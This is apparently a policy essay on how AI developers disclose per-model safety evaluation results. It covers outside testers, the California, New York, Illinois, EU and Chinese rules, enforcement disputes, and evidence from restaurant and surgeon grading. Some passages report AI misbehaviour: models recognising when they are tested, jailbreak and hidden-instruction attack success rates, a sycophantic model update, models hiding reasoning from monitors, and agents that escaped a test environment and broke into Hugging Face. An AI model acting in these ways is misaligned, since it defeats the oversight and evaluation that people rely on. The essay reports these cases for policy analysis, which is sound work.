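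Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Business Standard, the company considers its ways of measuring awareness imperfect. It has made some tests more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts, and it relies on other kinds of argument as well as test results. More realism should help, but a developer can't be sure it has removed every clue that a model is being tested, particularly when each new model may be better at noticing such clues.

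Awareness also makes comparisons less reliable. If only one of two models recognises that it is being tested, they take the same test under different conditions. A developer should therefore publish its estimate of awareness next to the score and explain how it made the estimate.

### One tester for many models

An outside organisation can solve part of the comparison problem by giving every model the same test. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, did this in January for seven models, five of which they tested on text. The figures are the percentages of safe answers:

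| Model | Standard tests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% | 54.26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | 41.17% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% | 31.43% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19% | 33.42% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% | 46.39% |

Doubao did much better than Grok on standard tests but much worse under attack. A developer's own report could not easily have shown this reversal. All five models have since been superseded, but the reversal is a good reason to publish both kinds of result.

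Readers can also use the published figures to correct the text. Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or near-last in every respect, although it came second of five under attack. They also write that all models did substantially worse under attack, but in their tests combining text with images, GPT-5.2 improved from 92.14% to 97.24%. They report testing 331 prompts from a set of 313, so two digits were probably swapped.

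A shared test can still favour some models. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, but they also used one of Alibaba's other Qwen models to remove easy prompts from three of the five standard tests, and another to judge the answers on four. The filter may have lowered Qwen3-VL's scores by leaving prompts that are hard for Qwen models, and the judge may have raised them by applying a standard of safety similar to Qwen3-VL's own. Small samples also weaken comparisons. On one test of 100 prompts, Doubao scored 95% and GPT-5.2 scored 92%. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, z is about 0.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

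Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is much larger, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models by December 2026. It tested 54 models against attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. Single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and nine for GPT-6.2 Sol, so readers have to check that two models were given the same tests before comparing them.

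Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. As a result, outsiders can't inspect the questions or rerun the tests, and have to trust Gray Swan instead of the developer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. There is no sign that this helped Nvidia on the existing tests. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result of any model against malicious instructions hidden in content, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

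### Who decides what an outside tester can publish

Gray Swan and other outside testers can publish what they like about a product that anyone can use, as in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A tester who needs an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, depends on the developer for access, so the developer may have some say over what the public learns.

The weakest arrangement is for the developer to summarise the outsider's findings itself. OpenAI did this in its brief account of how four private companies tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. It didn't name the companies there, so readers can't ask them whether they agree with the account. A section written by the outsider is better, though a developer that publishes it inside its own system card may still decide what it includes. Readers should be able to find out whether the developer could remove findings and whether it removed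 any.

It is even better if the outsider publishes separately, as METR did when it pointed out how much Anthropic had relied on its survey of 16 employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments after receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also acknowledged that it can't publish all its evidence, because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Readers would therefore see METR's conclusions and part of the evidence, which is too little to repeat the work but probably more than they would learn from a tester with only public access. It would help if METR also stated what kinds of information it had left out and whether it agreed with each omission.

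### Anthropic's advice to other developers

In November 2026 Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which recommends ways to make tests better. The company concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on tests somebody built. The paper defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model does the right thing, and treats tests of specific capabilities separately. Under that definition, most of the biology tests that STREAM covers wouldn't count as safety evaluations, so two companies could both promise to publish their "safety evaluations" and mean different things.

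Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers, since refusing to engage with a suicidal user is itself a failure. Anthropic also advises testing long conversations, because a model may handle the first message well but fail by the fifth. The single-message test of 200 requests would miss that failure.

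Anthropic recommends that developers start by defining what they want to measure, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. In separate guidance on wellbeing research, it suggests publishing how often the grader and human experts agreed, and considering a different model for grading than the ones being tested. The second suggestion would have been worth following for Ma and colleagues, because they used a Qwen judge.

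This advice is sensible and overlaps with much of STREAM. It would make each developer's results easier to check, but not necessarily easier to compare. Two companies could follow all of it, write different test requests, and publish results of 3% and 6% that aren't comparable.

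## What do laws require for each model?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety report for each new frontier model. The European Union asks for much more detail, but developers send the full report to a regulator. China requires developers to test a generative AI service before they open it to the public, but the government doesn't publish the results. None of these rules requires developers to publish test scores for every model.

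The American laws are closely related. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to match, through an amending bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), and the rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026.

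| Question | California, New York and Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | General-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Generative AI services for the mainland public that could sway public opinion |
| What triggers a report? | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | Release of a model, and later changes that undermine its safety case | Launch of the service |
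| Results or summaries? | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, from large developers only | Full results | Test results, as part of a filing |
| Who sees them? | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | The regulator |
| What can the developer remove? | Trade secrets, and details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | From the public summary, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Nothing is published, so the question doesn't arise |
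| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Warnings, orders to correct faults, suspension of the service |

### Which models the state laws cover

The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts later training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the laws cover the model. They don't cover a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, even if hundreds of millions of people use it.

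The training-compute threshold could exclude many cheaper models. Developers often train a small model partly on a larger one's answers, and the laws don't mention the compute used to train the larger model, so it probably doesn't count. If GPT-6 Luna took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish anything about it, including how much weaker its refusals are than Astra's.

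Outsiders can rarely check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, because developers seldom publish their training compute. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify when those definitions apply.

Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to summarise their risk assessments. A smaller company that trains a frontier model only has to publish its website address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Its report could therefore be complete without including any safety results. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would not face a fine under them.

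The laws don't cover companies that build agents on another company's model, unless they have trained a frontier model themselves. For example, a business that uses HubSpot's agent builder would get a report from OpenAI on the underlying model if that model was large enough, but no report on the agent.

### What "substantially modified" means

All three laws require a report before or when the developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". None of them defines "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and then follow that framework.

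In effect, the state enforces a standard that the developer writes. One company could promise a new report whenever a change to the weights raises a dangerous-capability score by five points. Another could promise one whenever its safety committee considers a change substantial. Both companies would have answered the question of when a new report is due, but a prosecutor would have little basis for enforcing the second promise.

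OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. Had the law applied, it would have required a new report only if the update counted as substantial under OpenAI's own criteria. Even then, the report would have covered catastrophic risks, which don't include flattery.

The laws are also unclear about whether new filters can make a new model. They define an AI model as a "system", which could include the filters around it, but they identify frontier models by the computing used in training, which suggests that the weights determine what counts as a model. If so, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a single model, since they share weights. Anthropic's joint card could satisfy the laws either way, because a developer may put the required information in a larger document, including a system card. The laws don't prohibit that document from covering several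 models, as long as it contains the information required for each.

A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Releasing a model to a few vetted organisations, as happened with Mythos, therefore counts as deployment, but giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not. OpenAI did not have to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra because it held the model back.

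Large developers must send the states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so a state may learn about an unreleased model long before customers do.

### Whether a summary without scores would comply

For each covered model, a large developer's report has to summarise four things: its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Suppose a company published only this:

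> We assessed the model for help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. It did not reach our threshold in any area. One outside firm took part in the cyberattack assessment. We applied the safeguards our framework requires for models at this level.

A report stating only that a model "did not reach our threshold" would probably comply, because the laws require summaries of results and that statement is a result. They don't require scores, test names, sample sizes, margins of error or the configuration tested. Under SB 53, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to match the best disclosures in the industry, which suggests that legislators considered requiring more and decided to leave it voluntary.

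The provisions of SB 53 that impose duties use the word "summaries". The phrase "standardized, and objective reporting" appears earlier, in the findings that explain why the legislature passed the law. California's attorney general could still make a respectable argument from those findings that four sentences no outsider can test don't achieve the act's purposes, since a later clause tells courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve them.

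Readers can learn a little more from a bare conclusion by checking it against the framework, which has to describe the company's thresholds. If the framework sets the biology threshold at 60% on a named test, a reader can work out that the model scored less than 60%. But if it defines the threshold as "meaningful help to a novice", the reader has to trust the company's judgement.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could violate this rule if it left out a test its model failed and wrote that the model had passed every test. But the laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an outsider who sees only the summary is unlikely to discover the missing test.

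The redaction rule has a similar weakness. A developer that removes information to protect trade secrets or security must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This is a good rule for a detailed report with a few gaps, but a company that writes only a vague summary doesn't have to explain what it left out, because it hasn't redacted anything.

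### Harms that the reports need not mention

The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

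The laws are clearly meant to address harms like the nerve-agent recipe in the 200-request test. A developer could publish a compliant report without revealing how its model answered the test's requests about phishing and eating disorders.

Many lawsuits concern these omitted harms. At least eight states were suing OpenAI by November 2026 over claims that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and suicide, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will continue to improve the model. A parent choosing between two chatbots would want results on these subjects, but the transparency laws don't require any.

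A legislator could defend limiting the scope to catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late and a short law about a few companies is easier to pass than a long one about every harm. But this limit means that a transparency report is not a general account of a model's safety.

### Where the three states differ

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in New York and California as identical. That is true of what a report has to contain. The frameworks differ slightly, since New York wants a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and California only asks how the developer approaches it. A thin framework might therefore pass in Sacramento and fail in Albany. The other differences are larger:

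| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports due | January 2026 | January 2027 | Probably January 2028 |
| Machine-readable summaries | No | No | Yes |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power to add publication duties without a new law | No | Yes | No |

Illinois's start date for transparency reports is unclear. The National Law Review (2026) gives it as 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the act takes effect a year earlier, with certain duties following in 2028. The act sets a 2028 start for frameworks and audits but gives no separate date for the reports. Under a literal reading, developers might have to publish the basic facts about a new model from January 2027. It would be odd to require the risk summaries before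 2028, because they depend on assessments made under a framework that needn't exist until then.

Only Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could then collect every large developer's summaries automatically and notice when a developer stops mentioning biology. However, the act doesn't define a common set of fields, so two companies' files could have almost nothing in common.

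New York's act leaves the most room for further requirements. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they serve safety and transparency. The office could conceivably require scores or a standard form. A developer would probably argue that the legislature chose to require summaries and that an office can't overrule it, so a court may have to decide how far the office's power extends.

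New York and Illinois will publish lists of large frontier developers that have filed a statement about who owns and runs them. Because the lists cover companies rather than models, someone who wants to know whether a particular model has a report will still have to search the developer's website.

### Who checks the reports

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom, who had called the bill a blueprint but later told an audience that it "does a little, not enough".

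*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, gives a more sympathetic account of SB 53, describing it as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. The study treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices still open, and calls for California to build up its evaluation capacity.

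The critics have the stronger argument about reports on individual models. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review reports of serious incidents, but it doesn't require any agency to read the transparency reports, compare them with the frameworks or repeat a test. The law does protect certain employees who report violations, and they may be the only people who can tell that a summary has left something out.

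Illinois has gone further by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the duties on frameworks and reports. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of published material. The developer has to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

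However, the audit is annual and covers the company rather than each model. An auditor might confirm that a developer published a report for each of six models and followed its framework, without rerunning any safety tests. State officials also may not see the full audit report. The National Law Review says they receive it, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version.

Two California laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate the auditors themselves. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws will have to register from January 2029, though Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors can't assess their own earlier work, and their reports must include the scope, the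 results with supporting documents, and any remedies. SB 813 also adds a voluntary tier of organisations with government credentials.

California will have a public register of auditors qualified to check safety claims. Developers do not have to hire them, so any particular model may go unchecked. However, an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability.

### The EU's report to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it covers more of a developer's models. The developer has to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds and keep technical documentation that includes the evaluation results. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can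 demand that documentation. The only document the act makes developers publish about each model is a summary of its training data.

Most of the detail about safety results is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show compliance some other way.

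Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, although the office can allow a short delay. The report explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and includes the evaluation results with random samples of the questions and the model's answers. This is close to the most detailed kind of disclosure, which lets others examine the evidence for themselves, but the report goes to officials who have a duty of confidentiality.

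The American laws are vague about when one report can cover several models and when a developer must update it. The Code lets a developer write one report for several models if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others. That would suit Fable and Mythos, or a cheaper model whose rating depends on a comparison with an older flagship. The developer must update a report when something undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, and about every six months for its most capable models.

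The public gets much less. A signatory only has to publish a summary of its Model Report if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and can omit commercial secrets and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. The signatory doesn't have to publish a summary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed in full.

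That exemption makes sense for a small model with no new abilities. It shouldn't automatically cover every cheaper model. The comparison includes safeguards as well as capabilities, so a model with Luna's weaker refusals might not qualify. But the developer makes the comparison first, and the public may not hear about it.

The EU allows larger fines than California. Its 3% maximum is €15 million for a company with a turnover of €500 million and €600 million for one with €20 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. The Commission gained the power to impose its fines in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

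### China's filing and testing rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the cyberspace regulator. The measures don't apply to a model that a developer keeps for research.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets unusually specific pass marks. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept much the same approach.

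The limit on needless refusals is sensible. But many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, so passing is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

The regulator publicly lists the services that have completed the process and names their providers, but it doesn't publish the services' scores. Since the pass marks are public, readers can infer that a listed service met them when it was tested. But they couldn't use the lists to tell a service that gave ten unacceptable answers in 1,000 from one that gave 100, because both would pass.

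Chinese developers can test their services and satisfy the regulator without publishing any results, which may partly explain the low disclosure rate that SemiAnalysis found among them. A foreign company that downloads the weights then has very little information about the model's safety.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for hacking. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that the company had launched without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do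 so.

In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that divides risk into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each new model is supposed to get a level from one to three in each category, and the level determines the safeguards. The Midas Project could not find these levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

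OpenAI denies breaking the law. It rated those models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, and published the results in system cards. It says this older policy remains the basis of its work on severe risks, and that the May document explains how this work fits the regulations. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for loss of control.

Astra's card contains a lot about loss of control, including how well the model can hide its reasoning from monitors. Readers probably learn more from this than they would from "level two" alone. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to summarise the assessments it makes under it. If OpenAI promised to assign levels and never did, it has a compliance problem even if the card is excellent. If it assigned them but kept them private, compliance depends on whether the card still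 summarises the results adequately.

In this dispute, OpenAI is legally exposed because it made a specific promise about each model. A competitor whose framework promised only to "consider" loss of control would have given the Midas Project almost nothing to complain about. Companies' lawyers may therefore prefer vaguer frameworks in future.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over how it tests models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He is suing under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He wants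 court-ordered changes, the profits from the allegedly risky practices, and penalties, which Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts at $2,500 per violation.

OpenAI responds that Bonta has singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it published both its own technical report and an independent one. No court has tested either side's claims.

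At least one of the models in the case had not been released, so no transparency report was due for it. Bonta's office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even the official who enforces SB 53 can struggle to get private information about a developer's models, which weakens the argument for relying on confidential reporting instead of publication.

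There is no public sign so far of a fine under SB 53. This proves little after less than a year, since investigations are slow and the law's terms are new. But it means there is no authoritative ruling yet on what a summary must contain or when a modification is substantial.

### Proposals in December 2026

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state and foreign legislators on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are company policies. Its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Legislators agree much less on what the public should learn from the tests of each model.

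AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, supports starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to fix particular tests in a statute, since a 2026 test may be useless by 2028, but a weaker reason not to require scores from whatever tests the developer ran.

Of the proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would most obviously affect individual models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the bill's provisions include mandatory model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set a uniform national standard.

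Mandatory model cards would give the public a document about each covered model, but how much readers learned would depend on what the cards had to contain. If the federal law accepted a card as brief as Google's for Gemini 4 Argon and replaced the state laws, the country could gain more cards but lose Illinois's machine-readable summaries and New York's power to ask for more information. A national rule requiring a standard set of results would be a clear improvement on all three.

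The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would also require developers to report incidents and preserve evidence, which could help investigators after a failure but wouldn't help a customer compare models before buying one. A broader bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in the summer.

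According to Tam's *United States*, none of the federal proposals had become law by late November. The federal government was relying on voluntary arrangements, including government cyber evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September.

California may again be the first to introduce new requirements. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) summarises recommendations from a group of experts, which Newsom released on 18 November. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

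The first two changes would fix the largest weakness in SB 53, that developers choose their own thresholds and then report whether they met them. With a common standard, "the model passed" would mean the same thing for every company. But developers could undergo independent testing without having to publish the findings, and the summary includes no requirement to release each model's results. Unless the legislature adds one, California could learn far more about each model while the public still gets only a summary.

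## Does publishing results make developers act more safely?

Publishing evaluation results makes a developer act more safely only if somebody reacts to a bad result, or if the developer expects a reaction and improves the model beforehand. Outsiders can't easily detect these early improvements, because the bad result never appears. There is little evidence from AI so far, but economists have studied public grades for restaurants and surgeons for more than twenty years.

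### Who could react

| Who reacts | How this could change conduct | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | They switch to a safer model and the developer loses sales | Buyers see the result before choosing, can compare it with a rival's, and have an acceptable alternative |
| Journalists and rivals | They embarrass the developer | The result is easy to explain, and the developer cares about its reputation |
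| Investors and insurers | They charge more for capital or cover, or refuse it | The result predicts a loss large enough to affect them |
| Courts and regulators | They penalise false statements and broken promises | The developer's words are specific, and officials can get the evidence |
| Employees | They cite the published standard when they object to a release | The standard is clear, and objecting won't cost them their jobs |

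Buyers are more likely to choose a model for safeguards that protect themselves than for safeguards that protect other people. A bank loses money if its assistant obeys malicious instructions in an email, so it has a reason to choose a model that resists them, but it loses nothing when somebody else uses the same model to plan a cyberattack. Publication also leads at least a few users to less safe models, because an attacker who reads the scores will choose a weak one.

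There are anecdotes about buyers who care whether developers publish safety information. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched the chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, the software developer Willison (2025) complained that it had no model card and that xAI's mistakes with Grok did not build developers' trust. A year later, Osmani wrote that some users wouldn't adopt Grok because of concerns about its governance, and that publishing its safeguards would strengthen the case for using it. Neither writer could say how many customers xAI had lost.

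Investors have more influence over xAI now that it is a public company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5 as its first release since going public. But share prices move for many reasons, and a safety score will matter to shareholders only if they expect it to lead to a lawsuit, a ban or lost sales. An insurer can ask for results in private before it agrees to cover a developer, so it may not need them to be published.

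### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed why companies might reveal their quality when no law requires it. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own score, and buyers can verify any score a developer publishes.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If no developer publishes, buyers value each one at the average, 50, so every developer that scores above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent developers score between 0 and 50, and value them at 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now publish too, and buyers value the rest at 12.5. After n rounds, only developers below 100 ÷ 2ⁿ are still silent. Eventually everyone but the very worst has published, so a law requiring publication would add nothing.

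The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), point out that buyers must be able to verify the information at no cost. Changing one assumption at a time in the same example gives quite different results:

| What changes | Who stays silent |
|---|---|
| Testing and publishing cost as much as 10 points of quality are worth | Developers below 20 |
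| Half of buyers ignore silence and still value it at 50 | Developers below 33 |
| Half of developers have never tested, and buyers can't tell which | Untested developers, and tested ones below about 41 |
| Buyers can't check any claim | Possibly nobody, since a developer that scores 10 can claim 90 |

In each of the first three cases, the borderline developer does equally well by publishing or staying silent. Suppose publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 10 points and the borderline developer scores t. Silent developers then score t ÷ 2 on average, so t − 10 = t ÷ 2, and t is 20. If instead half the buyers are inattentive and value silent developers at 50, while the other half value them at t ÷ 2, then t = 25 + t ÷ 4, and t is about 33.

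The untested developers have the largest effect and may also be the most realistic addition. Their average is 50 because nothing is known about them, and a developer with a bad result can withhold it and be mistaken for one of them. A buyer who finds no published results for a model usually can't tell whether the developer failed a test or never ran one.

People also seem too trusting of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to respond, and their expectations were right on average. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Buyers of AI models seldom get such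 feedback, because they rarely learn what a silent developer withheld. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County are a good parallel for AI developers that already run safety tests and could start publishing the results. Inspectors had visited the county's restaurants for years before restaurants had to display their grades in the window. The county voted for that rule in December 1997, a month after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. The rule took effect in January 1998, although individual cities could delay it.

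Jin and Leslie combined inspection scores, tax records showing the revenue of individual restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. They reported three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- An A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene before.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in illness in the hospital figure suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner. Higher scores alone would have been weaker evidence, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could damage a business.

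Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined that figure with much longer records and found that it didn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak, which investigators traced mainly to one egg ranch, had hit Southern California before grading began. Cases were already falling by 1998, including in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants:

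| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California and found almost the same "effect" of grading there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

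Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles still fell compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants nearby. That is possible, but the outbreak is the better explanation because cases fell in both counties before the rule existed.

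Daniel Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Customers probably responded to the grades, but without the hospital figure it is far less clear how much the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Ho had already studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). According to the Transparency Policy Project, his research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

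The effect of publishing a result also depends on how prominently customers see it. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. A bad score deep inside a 200-page AI safety report is unlikely to have the same effect.

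### Heart surgeons and their patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons usually know more about a patient than the data include. A surgeon could therefore improve a published death rate by declining some of the riskiest patients.

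*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with elderly patients in other states from 1987 to 1994. It measured illness by each patient's hospital care in the previous year. After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill, relative to the trend elsewhere.

Heart-attack patients in the two states showed no such decline. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals can't easily choose whom to admit. The population had apparently not become healthier, which suggests that surgeons had become more selective. In a separate survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

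The report cards also had benefits. More of the sickest heart-attack patients reached teaching hospitals, which are probably better on average, and healthier patients had slightly better outcomes. But among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital in the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

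Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care, but they looked only at patients who had surgery and so missed those whom surgeons had turned away. The published death rate could fall while sick people as a group did worse.

### What carries over to AI

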